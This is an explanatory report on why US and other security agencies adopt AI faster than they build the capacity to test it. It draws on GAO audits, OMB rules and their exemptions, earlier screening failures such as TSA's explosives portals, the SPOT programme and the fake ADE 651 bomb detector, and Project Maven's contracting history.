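# Why state security agencies adopt AI faster than they build the capacity to evaluate it

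## What evaluation capacity is and what audits can show

State security agencies are the public bodies that defend a country, gather intelligence, control its borders and enforce its laws. Since the late 2010s, armed forces, intelligence services, immigration authorities and police forces have adopted artificial intelligence (AI) for tasks such as picking out possible targets in aerial images, matching faces and drafting memos. They have been slower to develop ways to find out whether these systems work.

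The fullest public evidence comes from the United States, where the Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compared 11 agencies' lists of AI uses. The total rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, and uses of generative AI, which produces text or images on request, rose from 32 to 282. For *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), GAO interviewed officials at five agencies, including the Department of Defense (DOD, also called the Department of War since September 2025) and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Officials at all five reported trouble getting access to technical experts and working out how to test what they bought.

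### Adoption, evaluation and the six parts of capacity

Adoption means buying an AI system, or making it available to staff, for real work. Governments count adoption by use case, meaning one specific task for which an agency uses AI. Evaluation means measuring how well a system does its task, how it fails and how often, using a method the evaluators choose beforehand. Vendor demonstrations and favourable user comments do not qualify, because nobody has decided in advance what would count as failure.

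A false positive is a wrong alarm or match, and a false negative is a real case the system misses. How much an error rate matters depends on how rare the real cases are. Suppose a face recognition system scans a million travellers, 100 of whom are on a watchlist, and catches 90 of the 100 while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. Officers would receive about 10,000 false alarms and 90 correct ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be right. A laboratory test on equal numbers of listed and unlisted faces would give the same two error rates but would not show how few alarms would be right in use. This is one reason for operational tests, in which real users try a system in realistic conditions.

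Evaluation capacity is what an agency needs to evaluate the AI it uses and act on the results. It has six parts, and GAO's 2026 review contains examples of most of them being missing.

- Staff who can design a test and read its results. Officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), who were buying software to help assess benefit claims, struggled to set criteria for choosing a vendor because they had too little technical expertise.
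- Test data that resemble the real work. Staff at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) found that a model for spotting disaster damage in aerial images had difficulty telling types of dwelling apart, and they expected errors on regions unlike those in its training images. An agency with no labelled images of its own would discover such errors only after a disaster.
- Access to the system. An agency that cannot query a model on its own terms has only the vendor's figures to go by.
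- Money for repeated tests as well as for the purchase. Staff of the Army's Project Linchpin, which builds shared AI infrastructure, told auditors that buyers often budget for training a model and overlook what it costs to support afterwards. A model that nobody can afford to test again may get worse unnoticed.
- Time. FEMA officials with a deadline to meet bought a generative AI tool for disaster planning through an existing contract, and its terms left them unable to require testing after the award.
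- Authority to change or drop a system that does badly. Without it a poor result alters nothing. VA had this authority and used it in January 2023, when it retired a tool that searched veterans' survey answers for signs of suicidal thinking, because the tool improved too little on existing ones to justify its cost.

In the VA case, the officials in charge failed to write down any lessons, although the department had several other AI purchases under way for suicide prevention. This report uses "error feedback" to mean information about a system's mistakes that reaches the people who decide whether to keep, change or drop it. Agencies can lack error feedback even when somebody has noticed the mistakes. GAO checked the AI policies of DOD, DHS, VA and the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, and found that none required officials to record lessons from AI purchases.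 All four agreed to change this.

Access to AI systems has become harder to get as agencies have moved to general-purpose commercial models. Vinh X. Nguyen, the first chief responsible AI officer of the National Security Agency, wrote in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, that the United States is a leading customer for a technology it "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from". A government in that position must negotiate for access it would automatically have to its own system.

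### Who is supposed to check

Programme testers are the evaluators closest to a system. They work for the office buying it and test it against that office's requirements. Some are contractors, such as the company that Project Linchpin pays for test and evaluation services. Independent test offices answer to somebody other than the buyer. DOD's is the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which oversees operational tests. Inspectors general audit and investigate from inside a US agency but are legally independent of its management. National auditors, such as GAO in the US and the National Audit Office in Britain, report to the legislature.

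Checkers further removed from a programme are freer to report bad news but take longer to do so. A programme tester can run the system within a week, whereas GAO worked for eighteen months on its 2026 review, which covered contracts dated between September 2018 and February 2025. National auditors also rarely run an AI system themselves. They mostly examine whether the agency did, so their findings depend on someone closer to the programme having produced test results.

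### The rules and their exemptions

The main American rules come from two memoranda that the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued on 3 April 2025. The first, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, governs how agencies use AI. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" uses, where the output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Before deploying such a system, an agency must test it in a way that reflects real-world outcomes. If the vendor does not share the model and code, the agency must query the service and observe the outputs, or provide test data and collect the results. It must also write an impact assessment, have someone who took no part in the development review it, and get the signature of the official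 who accepts the risk. After deployment, it must monitor the system. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document all this, and they must stop any high-impact use that does not comply.

Much of this was already in the Biden administration's 2024 rules. According to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, OMB kept the testing, assessments and waivers, added a requirement to disclose waivers publicly, and removed some uses from its list of those presumed to be high-impact. Biometric identification, which includes face recognition, stayed on the list.

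The second memorandum, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), or M-25-22, governs purchases. Agencies evaluating offers must test the proposed systems "to the greatest extent practicable". Contracts must let the agency keep testing afterwards, for instance every three or six months, and must oblige the vendor to give it the access and time to do so. For independent evaluations, the agency must use data that it has defined itself, that resemble what the system will meet in use, and that the vendor cannot see. A vendor that knew the test questions could tune its product to them, and the score would then be a poor guide to how it handles new cases. OMB allows vendors to run the tests themselves, provided that the agency watches closely and, where practicable, could reproduce the results. The rules apply to solicitations issued from 30 September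 2025 onwards, and to older contracts only when an agency renews or extends them.

Both memoranda give agencies several ways to avoid their requirements. M-25-22 calls for testing before award "to the greatest extent practicable", wording soft enough that GAO's summary lists such testing among the things agencies "are encouraged" to do. Pilot projects of limited scale and duration are exempt from the high-impact rules if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. That officer can also waive a requirement that would raise overall risk or create an unacceptable impediment to critical operations, but is also responsible for promoting AI in the agency, which is an awkward combination. A system whose output is only one input among many may not count as high-impact. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reported in August that the government's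 personnel office had judged AI support for evaluating job applicants likely to fall outside the high-impact category.

The widest exemption for security agencies covers national security systems. US law defines these by function: intelligence work, command of military forces, equipment that is an integral part of a weapon, and systems critical to military or intelligence missions, except those used for routine administration such as payroll. Neither M-25-21 nor M-25-22 applies to AI that forms part of such a system. M-25-22 does not apply to intelligence agencies at all, and OMB only encourages them to follow the high-impact practices in M-25-21. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact when it drives attack measures that could seriously injure people, but most military weapons are national security systems and are therefore exempt. The rules cover a face recognition tool at an immigration agency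 unless it belongs to a national security system. They do not cover state and local police, because OMB instructs only federal agencies.

AI in national security systems had its own framework, issued with the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* in October 2024. It included a list of prohibited uses, a high-impact category, and risk assessments before deployment. On 5 June 2026 President Trump replaced that memorandum with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which also rescinded its "associated guidance". The new memorandum ordered a governance policy for these systems within 90 days (by 3 September 2026), as consistent with M-25-21 as appropriate, and gave defence and intelligence chiefs 120 days (until 3 October) to submit standard methods for testing. The test methods go to two White House officials for review, and to the public only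 "where appropriate", so outsiders may be unable to tell how demanding they are. The memorandum also confirmed that M-25-21 was still OMB's guidance for everything else.

European law has a similar boundary. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, excludes systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a company operates them. The Act does cover police and border authorities, and it classes many of their uses as high-risk, which brings duties on testing, documentation and human oversight. Those uses are registered in a part of the EU database that the public cannot see. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them.

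### What an audit can prove

Audits are good at establishing that something does not exist. GAO's auditors read the AI policies of four departments and found no requirement to record lessons, which settled the matter for those departments at that date. An audit can also establish that a test plan is missing or that a contract has no performance terms. An agency that cannot produce a test report has not shown that its system works, but the system may still work.

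How common these problems are is much harder to establish. In 2026 GAO examined 13 AI purchases, chosen for variety, and warned that the sample does not generalise. Four were DOD projects picked from a classified list of more than 200 AI activities, so outsiders cannot judge how typical they are. The agreement among the five agencies also needs a caveat, because GAO started with problems that a majority of them had raised and then checked that these were issues at all five. An official asked to confirm a shortage of experts has little reason to deny it. However, GAO picked DOD and DHS partly because their AI buying was relatively mature, so the sample was not limited to the least prepared agencies. All 44 contracts and agreements that GAO analysed predate M-25-22, so the review cannot show whether the 2025 rules improved anything.

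Secrecy further limits what the public can learn from audits, because inspectors general and GAO issue some reports only in classified form and publish others without the sensitive findings. The withheld material is likely to concern the systems with the most serious consequences.

The inventories GAO uses to count AI uses also have gaps. DOD does not have to publish one, though GAO noted in 2026 that the department was taking some steps to identify its AI activities. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) excludes AI in national security systems, AI in the intelligence agencies, and most AI for basic or applied research. Of the 11 agencies behind the rise from 571 to 1,110 uses, only DHS is mainly a security agency; the others include NASA, the National Science Foundation and the Department of the Interior. The rise is good evidence of how fast the US government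 as a whole adopted AI, but only indirect evidence about military, intelligence and border agencies.

The entries also mix planned uses with actual ones. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found about 1,200 current and planned uses in the inventories for fiscal year 2022, of which about 200 were in use. Fifteen of the 20 inventories had incomplete or inaccurate data, and two included items that the agencies later decided were not AI. The ninefold growth in generative AI also includes planned uses. Of the 282 uses in 2024, 84 were only a documented need and another 75 were still in acquisition or development, so more than half were not yet adoption as defined above. Definitions also change, and the Department of Energy and NASA reported fewer uses in 2024 after a clarification of what counts as research.

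### How to measure "faster"

Testing the claim that adoption outruns evaluation requires growth rates for both. The adoption figures are the number of systems in use, the number of people using them, and spending. The evaluation figures are the numbers of testers, tests, and systems whose current version has been tested.

The most informative single measure is coverage, the number of tested systems *T* divided by the number of systems in use *U*. Adoption is outpacing evaluation when *U* grows by a larger factor than *T*, so that *T*/*U* falls. If agencies had tested a quarter of the 571 uses in 2023, about 143, they would have needed to test about 278 of the 1,110 in 2024 to keep coverage the same. Growth rates alone can mislead, because a test team that triples from two people to six may still be far too small.

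Coverage has weaknesses too. It gives the same weight to a tool with ten users as to GenAI.mil, the chatbot platform that DOD opened to its whole workforce, and the same weight to a spelling aid as to a system that proposes targets. The ratio can understate evaluation when one good test serves several uses of the same model, and overstate it when a vendor's update has made last year's test obsolete. Some of the shortfall is also not due to neglect. Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology told GAO that well-defined, universal tests for AI do not yet exist because the systems are so varied.

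Public data on AI adoption are much easier to find than data on evaluation. Agencies count their AI uses every year, and Congress recently appropriated about $1.7 billion for AI across the government. M-25-21 could yield figures on how many high-impact uses meet its testing requirement, since agencies must be ready to report this to OMB for each use, but that process does not cover national security systems. Testers are even harder to count. In 2023 GAO recommended that the personnel office establish or update an occupational category for AI work. By May 2024 the office had estimated the number of AI-related positions and forecast their growth, but it had not set up the category. Even a complete count of AI staff would not separate testers from builders. Figures for testers therefore come from individual offices such as DOT&E, whose staffing and workload are on record.

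## Security screening devices bought before AI without proof that they worked

Security agencies also skimped on evaluation in three earlier cases that did not involve AI. Two were at the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the branch of DHS that screens airline passengers, which installed walk-through explosives detectors and trained thousands of officers to spot suspicious behaviour. In the third, Iraq's security forces equipped their checkpoints with a hand-held bomb detector that turned out to be a fraud. These cases count against the explanation that agencies skimp on evaluating AI because models change quickly and are hard for outsiders to inspect. They show that the gap between adoption and evaluation can open without AI, but not how often it does, because all three are notorious failures.

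### Explosives trace portals at US airports

An explosives trace portal is a booth that blows puffs of air at a passenger to shake loose particles, then tests them for explosives. After suicide bombers attacked Russian airliners in 2004, TSA wanted portals quickly. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2009) describes what happened next.

In 2004 TSA tested early models from General Electric and Smiths Detection in the laboratory and at a few airports. Both companies then modified their machines, and TSA ran more laboratory tests in early 2005. The results suggested that the portals were not reliable. TSA had checked only some of its 157 functional requirements, and officials could not tell the auditors which ones or why they had left out the rest. TSA had also discovered that the machines in the airport trials were configured differently from those in the laboratory. The manufacturers needed more than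 six months to recreate the versions that had passed, during which TSA decided to buy General Electric's portal without competition. It began installing Smiths machines in July 2005 and General Electric ones in January 2006, without an operational test of either final model.

TSA required a portal to run for 1,460 hours between critical failures. From January to May 2006, the General Electric machines averaged 559 hours, partly because airports are dirty and humid. One official said the earlier airport trials had collected too little data to reveal the problem. In June 2006, less than a year after the first installation, TSA stopped deploying portals. By then it had bought 207 and installed 101 at 36 airports. Blogger Paul (2009), writing on TSA's website, put the total cost at about $29.6 million, of which $6.2 million was for maintenance.

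TSA found out about the breakdowns because officers could see when a machine had stopped, but using the portals at airports did not show whether a working one would detect explosives. When GAO asked, TSA could not say whether the portals did better than existing screening procedures, yet it had left 90 of them in service. (The public version of the audit omits the detailed test results because TSA treated them as sensitive.) Software gives users even less warning than a portal, because a model runs just as smoothly when its output is wrong.

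TSA had removed all 101 portals by April 2011, according to GAO. TSA also adopted operational tests for new checkpoint equipment and wrote a plan to ensure that airports receive the configuration that passed. Pressure to buy quickly had returned by then. After a man tried to bomb Northwest flight 253 on 25 December 2009, TSA raised its planned number of body scanners from 878 to 1,800 and decided to use them for primary screening where feasible. GAO responded in March 2010 by citing TSA's experience with the portals.

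### Behaviour detection at US airports

TSA's other programme relied on people, but it worked much like a detector. Under Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT), pairs of officers watched the checkpoint queue and gave passengers points for signs of stress, fear or deception. Officers learned to recognise 94 such signs. A passenger who reached a set score got a pat-down, a bag search and some casual questions. If the score was higher still, or the officers found something such as a forged passport, they called the police.

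TSA tried SPOT at several New England airports in 2003 and 2004 to see whether it was practical to use there, and did not design the trial to show whether it found dangerous people. National deployment began in fiscal year 2007. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013) reports that by 2012 about 3,000 officers were using it at 176 airports and TSA had spent about $900 million. Auditors had already warned in May 2010 that TSA had never validated the method's scientific basis, and TSA spent nearly $400 million on it over the next two fiscal years.

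For the 2013 report, the auditors reviewed four meta-analyses, which pool the results of other studies and together covered more than 400 studies from 60 years of research on detecting lies. People who judged by behaviour alone were right 54% of the time, about as often as by guessing. One meta-analysis found that people with training in fields such as law enforcement did no better than people without it. Another found that liars move their hands and feet less than truthful people, although most people believe the opposite. TSA therefore had no good scientific reason to expect SPOT to succeed. The research does not prove that SPOT failed, because much of it concerns lying in experiments and there is little research on whether behaviour reveals an intention to attack.

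DHS published its own study of SPOT in April 2011. At 43 airports, it compared 23,265 passengers whom officers had picked by SPOT points with 71,589 picked at random. SPOT was between 4 and 52 times more likely than random selection to find a "high-risk" passenger, depending on whether that meant someone with a forged document, someone with a serious prohibited or illegal item, or someone who was arrested. But the officers who searched the passengers knew how each one had been selected, and may have searched the random group less thoroughly. At one airport, officers called out numbers they had made up instead of using random ones. The arrest measure was also skewed, because passengers picked by SPOT started screening with points already and so reached the threshold for calling the police more easily. DHS had convened 12 researchers and law enforcement professionals to review the method, but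 it withheld the study data and the full report from them on security grounds.

GAO concluded that the study could not establish whether SPOT worked. DHS objected that the auditors had introduced errors by using different statistical techniques, and the auditors replied that they had first reproduced the results with the contractor's own techniques. Even a better comparison would not have shown whether SPOT could catch terrorists. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, had pointed out in a 2008 review for DOD that catching drug smugglers or people with outstanding warrants is no evidence of an ability to catch terrorists.

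Figures from everyday use were no more informative. At 49 airports over two years, officers referred about 61,000 passengers for extra screening. They passed about 8,700 of these on to the police, who arrested 365, or 0.6% of the 61,000. The recorded reasons for arrest included forged documents, suspected drugs, undeclared currency and immigration offences. TSA said that 50 to 60 cases had gone to other agencies to check for links to terrorism, but its officials rarely, if ever, heard what the investigators found, so they got little or no feedback on the programme's errors.

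DHS rejected the recommendation to limit SPOT's funding until it had valid evidence. Congress then withheld $25 million from TSA's headquarters budget in 2015 until the agency reported on its evidence. In fiscal year 2017 TSA ended the separate programme and began moving about 2,660 officers into ordinary screening, according to GAO. TSA had cut its list of signs from 94 to 36 and cited 178 sources to support them. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) found no valid evidence for 28 of the 36 signs.

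### The ADE 651 in Iraq

The ADE 651 was a pistol grip with a swivelling antenna that was supposed to swing towards explosives and weapons. A British company, ATSC, sold it to Iraq and other countries. By late 2009 nearly every Iraqi police checkpoint had one, and officers normally used it instead of searching vehicles, according to Bend Bulletin's *Iraqis’ bomb detectors seen as all but useless* (2009). The interior ministry's inspector general reported that the ministry had bought 800 for $32 million in 2008 and a larger, unspecified number for $53 million, without competition. Iraqi officials had paid up to $60,000 apiece.

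Hone (2013), the London judge who sentenced the company's director in *R -v- James McCormick*, said that each device cost less than $50 to make and detected explosives "no better than random chance". The design came from a failed American golf ball detector.

Misses were much easier to see in Iraq than at American airports. DefenceTalk reported that on 25 October 2009 bombers brought almost two tonnes of explosives into central Baghdad and killed 153 people. Some police officers had already lost faith in the device; one captain told NZ Herald that "time and again we have found it is useless". The head of an explosives centre at Sandia, an American national laboratory, said it had tested several similar devices and none had performed better than chance. The American general who oversaw police training in Iraq said publicly that he had no confidence in them.

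Defenders of the wand explained away its errors. When it signalled and a search found nothing, police blamed perfume, air freshener or gold fillings, according to a New York Times report quoted in Truthdig's *Magic Bomb Wand Would Be Funny if It Didn’t Kill People*. When the wand missed something, its supporters blamed the operator, who had to be rested and have a steady pulse. Skeptic's *Those Damn Magic Sticks* retells a demonstration in which Major General Jihad al-Jabiri, who was in charge of countering explosives, put a grenade and a machine pistol in plain view in his office. The wand failed for a reporter but worked for a policeman, who could see where the weapons were. Because nobody had agreed beforehand on what would count as failure, the general could treat this as a success.

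Police kept using the device for months after British authorities warned the Iraqi government that it was a sham (StrategyPage, 2013). By May 2013 an Iraqi general was in jail on charges of taking millions of dollars in bribes to buy the devices, and the company's director had received a ten-year sentence in London. SpaceWar reported that the devices were still in use even then.

Missing feedback is therefore only part of the explanation, because officials who might be taking bribes have a reason to ignore even clear evidence of failure. But even the Baghdad bombings were weaker evidence against the wand than they seem, because a successful attack does not show which checkpoint the bombers passed through or why the guards there let them go. Hone was satisfied that the fraud had in all probability contributed to deaths and injuries, but he accepted that nobody could prove it had caused any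 particular one, since Iraqi checkpoints also had other detectors.

### Why ordinary use does not reveal misses

TSA's record on SPOT would have been uninformative even if its officials had been perfectly diligent. Suppose a million travellers pass a detector that wrongly flags 1% of harmless people, as in the earlier watchlist example, but only ten travellers are carrying bombs. The table compares a version that detects 90% of the bombs with one that detects 10%.

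| Outcome | Detects 90% | Detects 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers flagged | 9 | 1 |
| Harmless travellers flagged | about 10,000 | about 10,000 |
| Bombers let through | 1 | 9 |

Officers search only the people the detector flags, so they can fill in the top two rows but not the bottom one. The total number of alarms would differ by only eight between the two versions, while the number of false alarms normally varies by about 100 either way from one group of a million travellers to the next.

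The number of bombers caught does not show how good a detector is, because it depends on both the detection rate and the number of bombers who came, and neither is known. Nine catches could mean that the detector found 90% of ten bombers or 10% of ninety. The auditors had this problem with SPOT, because nobody knew how many high-risk passengers there were among ordinary travellers. In most years there are no bombers among a million travellers, so a good detector and a bad one both catch none.

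The same blind spot affects any system whose alarms decide who gets checked. With face recognition, for example, officers follow up the matches and rarely learn whom the software failed to match. One remedy is to search a random sample of the people the detector passed, as DHS tried to do in its SPOT study. This works for fairly common things such as forged documents, but not for bombers. If ten in every million passengers were bombers, the 71,589 randomly selected passengers in the study would have included, on average, fewer than one.

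When threats are very rare, only deliberate testing can show how often a checkpoint misses them. Testers have to send known threats through it and count how many get past.

### How many staged cases a test needs

If a detector misses none of *n* staged threats, its true miss rate is, with 95% confidence, below about 3/*n* (the statistical "rule of three").

If a detector's true miss rate is *p*, its chance of catching all *n* staged threats is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% limit is the value of *p* at which a perfect score would happen only 5% of the time. For small *p*, (1 − *p*)^*n* is close to e^(−*pn*), which equals 0.05 when *pn* is about 3. A detector that catches all 30 staged threats could therefore still have a miss rate as high as about 10%, and showing that it misses fewer than 1% takes about 300 tests without a miss. If it misses one, the number of tests needed rises to about 470.

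These figures are also minimums, because they apply to one kind of threat and one version of the machine. A new configuration, like the ones the portal manufacturers sent to the airport trials, needs a new test. The staged cases must resemble real ones, and the operator must not know which cases they are. General al-Jabiri's demonstration did not meet these conditions, so even 300 repetitions would not have shown that the device worked.

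Exposing a bad detector takes far fewer cases. According to the New York Times report that Truthdig quoted, a guard and a driver for the newspaper, both licensed to carry firearms, drove two rifles and ammunition through nine Baghdad checkpoints without anyone finding them. If the ADE 651 wand had detected 90% of weapons, the probability of nine misses in a row would have been one in a billion. Even at a detection rate of 30%, it would have been about 4%. That one day of driving produced better evidence about the device than years of use at hundreds of checkpoints, although the calculation assumes that guards pointed the wand at the car each time, which the report does not establish.

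### Agencies that can see their results and agencies that cannot

The political scientist James Q. Wilson gave a general account of this problem in *Bureaucracy* (1989). He classified public agencies by whether managers can observe what their staff do (outputs) and what that work achieves (outcomes). In production organisations, such as pensions offices, managers can observe both. In procedural organisations, such as armed forces in peacetime, they can observe the work but not the results. In craft organisations, such as armies at war, they can observe the results but not most of the work. In coping organisations, such as schools and police forces, they can observe little of either.

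SPOT fits the procedural type. Wilson argued that managers who cannot see results tend to manage by procedure, and TSA did so. It tracked referrals and arrests and sent teams to check whether officers followed standard operating procedures. According to GAO, those teams were not generally designed to check whether officers interpreted the signs consistently, let alone whether the signs pointed to dangerous people.

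A pensions office learns of some errors without looking for them. A pensioner who is paid too little will complain, and a clerk can look up the right amount. But a pensioner who is paid too much has little reason to call, so even a production organisation like this has to check a random sample of its payments to find both kinds of error. It can do so cheaply because the errors are common enough to turn up in a sample.

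TSA is a harder test of Wilson's scheme because it gets feedback on some of its work and none on the rest. Its X-ray screeners look for bombs that are as rare as the people SPOT was meant to find. TSA measures how well they do with a system called Threat Image Projection, which GAO describes in its 2009 report. While a screener checks real luggage, the system inserts pictures of guns or explosives into the X-ray images of some bags. It records whether the screener spots each one, so TSA has data on misses even if no attacker ever comes. If the screener calls for a search, the system discloses that the threat was not real. GAO reported in 2017 that TSA had data on the effectiveness of its checkpoint and baggage screening and its explosives-detecting dogs, but none for behaviour detection or the air marshals who travel on flights.

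An agency therefore has some choice over whether it can observe its results. Wilson's categories describe the feedback an agency gets without seeking it, and TSA got more by staging cases. Staging works better for some tasks than others. An inserted picture of a bomb can look much like a real one on an X-ray screen, but a volunteer with a dummy bomb does not feel what a real bomber feels and may show none of the same signs. So tests of behaviour detection would be less conclusive than tests of X-ray screening, however many volunteers TSA used.

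## Project Maven and the purchase of AI without written requirements

A staged test proves little unless someone has decided beforehand how well the system must perform. When DOD began buying AI in 2017 to search drone video, it put off that decision so it could move quickly. The programme, Project Maven, has since grown into a platform that US forces use to plan strikes. Its officials have told auditors what problems the missing requirements caused and how they began to set them.

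### From drone video to a command platform

The deputy secretary of defense created Project Maven, formally the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, in April 2017 to field software that would help analysts get through the video that aircraft and drones record. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) describes a public demonstration by Cameron Stanley, who later led the project and by 2026 was DOD's chief AI official. He explained that people who watch a screen for 16 hours get tired and miss things, so Maven's models detect and tag objects and people of interest to show analysts where to look.

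Several suppliers built the early models. According to the Department of Defense inspector general's *Evaluation of Contract Monitoring and Management for Project Maven* (2022), Maven and an Army contracting office made five awards between September 2018 and February 2020. ECS Federal received three contracts, MORSE Corporation received one, and Carnegie Mellon University and its academic partners received a research agreement.

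Around 2022 DOD began dividing the project, mostly between the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery, and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), whose job is both to spread AI through DOD and to oversee its responsible use. Congress held up the handover, according to an official cited in Demarest's *Pentagon’s Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says* (2022). Defense Daily's *Project Maven Transitions to Program of Record* (2023) reported that NGA's part became a programme of record on 7 November 2023, after nine months of intensive work on requirements. A programme of record has its own line in the defence budget and a place in DOD's five-year spending plan.

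Two systems now share the Maven name. NGA Maven uses computer vision to find potential targets in imagery for people to assess. The Maven Smart System, supplied by the software company Palantir, puts such detections on a shared map alongside other intelligence, tracks targets and recommends weapons. *Pentagon to push AI battlefield integration with focus on Maven* (Manson, 2026) reports that it has also incorporated Claude, a general-purpose model from the AI company Anthropic. The public evidence about missing requirements comes from NGA officials, while the growth figures are for Palantir's platform.

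Project Maven has grown quickly. In May 2024 DOD gave Palantir a five-year contract worth up to $480 million to bring the Maven platform to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US forces in a region or for a function such as transport (Albon, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*, 2024). A year later DOD raised the limit to nearly $1.3 billion. By March 2026 every combatant command was using the platform, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

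The war with Iran increased demand further. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said that Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by 22 September (Harper (2026), *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). On 1 October, a new licence opened it to all Marine Corps commands, including the reserves. Previously, only certain commands could use it, and only on one secret network (Terrill (2026), *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Palantir is also selling to allies. In December, Poland signed a $300 million contract to bring the company's software into every branch of its armed forces (Udinmwen (2026), *Poland is bringing Palantir into every military branch*).

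### Why an evaluation needs a requirement

Suppose an office asks for software that "shall help analysts find trucks in drone video". It tests two models on 1,000 video frames that contain 500 trucks, with these invented results.

| Result | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Trucks found | 450 | 350 |
| Trucks missed | 50 | 150 |
| False alarms | 400 | 20 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 53% | 95% |

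Both models help analysts find trucks, so both meet the requirement. A model that found ten trucks would meet it too. The office cannot decide from the measurements in the table whether to accept either model, because nobody has said how many missed trucks or false alarms would be too many.

A testable version might read: "On 1,000 frames of night-time drone video that the vendor has never seen, the software shall find at least 85% of the trucks that two analysts have marked, with no more than 500 false alarms." Model A passes this test and Model B fails. The standard suits an analyst who will check every alert and mainly wants to avoid missing anything. If the alerts went straight onto a list of proposed targets, the office might instead require that 90% of them be right, which Model B would achieve and Model A would not. Which model is better depends on how the alerts will be used, and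 only the buyer can decide that.

Object detectors usually attach a confidence score to everything they find, and the user chooses the score above which the software raises an alert. With a lower threshold, the software finds more trucks but also raises more false alarms, so two systems with different results could be the same model at different thresholds. Without a written requirement, a vendor can choose the threshold after seeing the results and quote whichever figure looks best.

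The requirement should also specify the size of the test, because a small test, like a few staged threats at a checkpoint, gives only a rough estimate of performance. A model that finds 18 of 20 trucks could have a true detection rate of only about 70%.

An office could avoid setting a threshold by comparing analysts who have the software with analysts who do not. This may be the more useful test, but the office still has to define better performance, because analysts with the software might find more trucks and also mistake more objects for trucks.

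Requirements can also go out of date. Maven started as an aid for people watching video, a job for which Model A's errors are tolerable. In Stanley's 2026 demonstration, a detection passed into a workflow where users compare courses of action, pick a weapon and order the strike, all in one system. A detection rate that was good enough for watching video is weak evidence that the system is good enough for planning and ordering strikes.

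### What the early contracts lacked

NGA officials told GAO for its 2026 review of AI purchases that DOD first funded Maven without well-defined or documented requirements to get new capabilities as quickly as possible. Maven used Agile development, in which programmers deliver software in small, frequent instalments and adjust it as they go. The officials learned that without clear requirements in the contracts, they could not hold vendors to account for the weekly deliverables this method needs. If a contract does not state how many trucks a model must find, a vendor can meet its terms by delivering a weak model on time, and the buyer has little to enforce.

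The inspector general had been more favorable in January 2022, concluding after a year of work on the five early awards that officials had monitored them successfully and in line with procurement rules. Those rules call for a performance work statement, which sets measurable standards for the contractor, and a surveillance plan, which describes how officials will check that the contractor meets them. Maven's four contracts had both. The project team met contractors every week and inspected the algorithms' performance in each round of testing and fielding.

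The two accounts are compatible, because the inspector general examined whether officials had followed the rules for overseeing contracts, not whether the models were accurate enough. The contractors supplied the work statements, which DoD OIG describes as containing reporting requirements and checkpoints. A vendor can satisfy these with a poor model. Still, the contracts may have been more specific than NGA's officials implied, since DOD withheld parts of the published evaluation that may contain accuracy standards. NGA's officials were also criticising an approach that DOD chose before their agency took over, which is easier than criticising one's own decision.

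The inspector general criticised the Project Maven team for never writing down its metrics and procedures for monitoring. The team considered them provisional because AI was changing quickly and DOD's existing procedures did not cover it. As a result, the capacity to evaluate Maven depended on what a few people knew. One of them, the project's chief, spent considerable time as technical monitor on all the contracts because few people in DOD understood AI development. The chief was therefore checking the work of contractors on whom the project's success depended. The project was about to move to a new owner, and the inspector general warned that its methods could be lost. The team responded with a standard operating procedure and an acquisition guide, and the inspector general closed its recommendation on the issue.

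Vague requirements are also a problem outside AI. In 2018 the same inspector general found that the Defense Contract Management Agency, which oversees contracts for the rest of DOD, had bought $56.4 million of information technology services with poorly defined or missing work statements. But AI makes the problem worse because models usually fail without visible signs, unlike many ordinary programs.

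In its reply to the inspector general, DOD's acquisition office made a good case against fixing every requirement at the start. It argued that programmes need room to change as they learn, and suggested that officials and contractors agree on the criteria at the beginning of each sprint, a short development period that lasted 90 days at Maven. This would be enough for a proper evaluation if they wrote the criteria down before the work began and did not revise them after seeing the results. DOD could therefore have moved fast and still had requirements by writing a short one every three months.

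### What Maven's officials changed

Maven's officials later corrected much of this. They put increasingly specific AI requirements into follow-on contracts, and at the time of GAO's review they were adding metrics and model performance requirements before awarding more contracts. GAO cited the programme as one of two examples other buyers could learn from, but it did not publish the thresholds, so outsiders cannot tell how demanding they are.

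The officials also said they gave several AI vendors relatively small contracts so they could test the products before committing to larger purchases. This lets a buyer compare rival models on the same data and drop the weaker ones at little cost. To judge the results, Maven assembled teams of computer scientists, software engineers, testers, cybersecurity experts and product managers. It also studied its AI costs over time to produce an estimate that includes the cost of sustaining the system.

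Officials struggled to work out, before signing contracts, which data and intellectual property rights they would need to keep later purchases competitive. They held a two-day meeting of legal, programme and contracting staff on the subject and wrote more specific terms into later contracts, but told the auditors that they still needed training.

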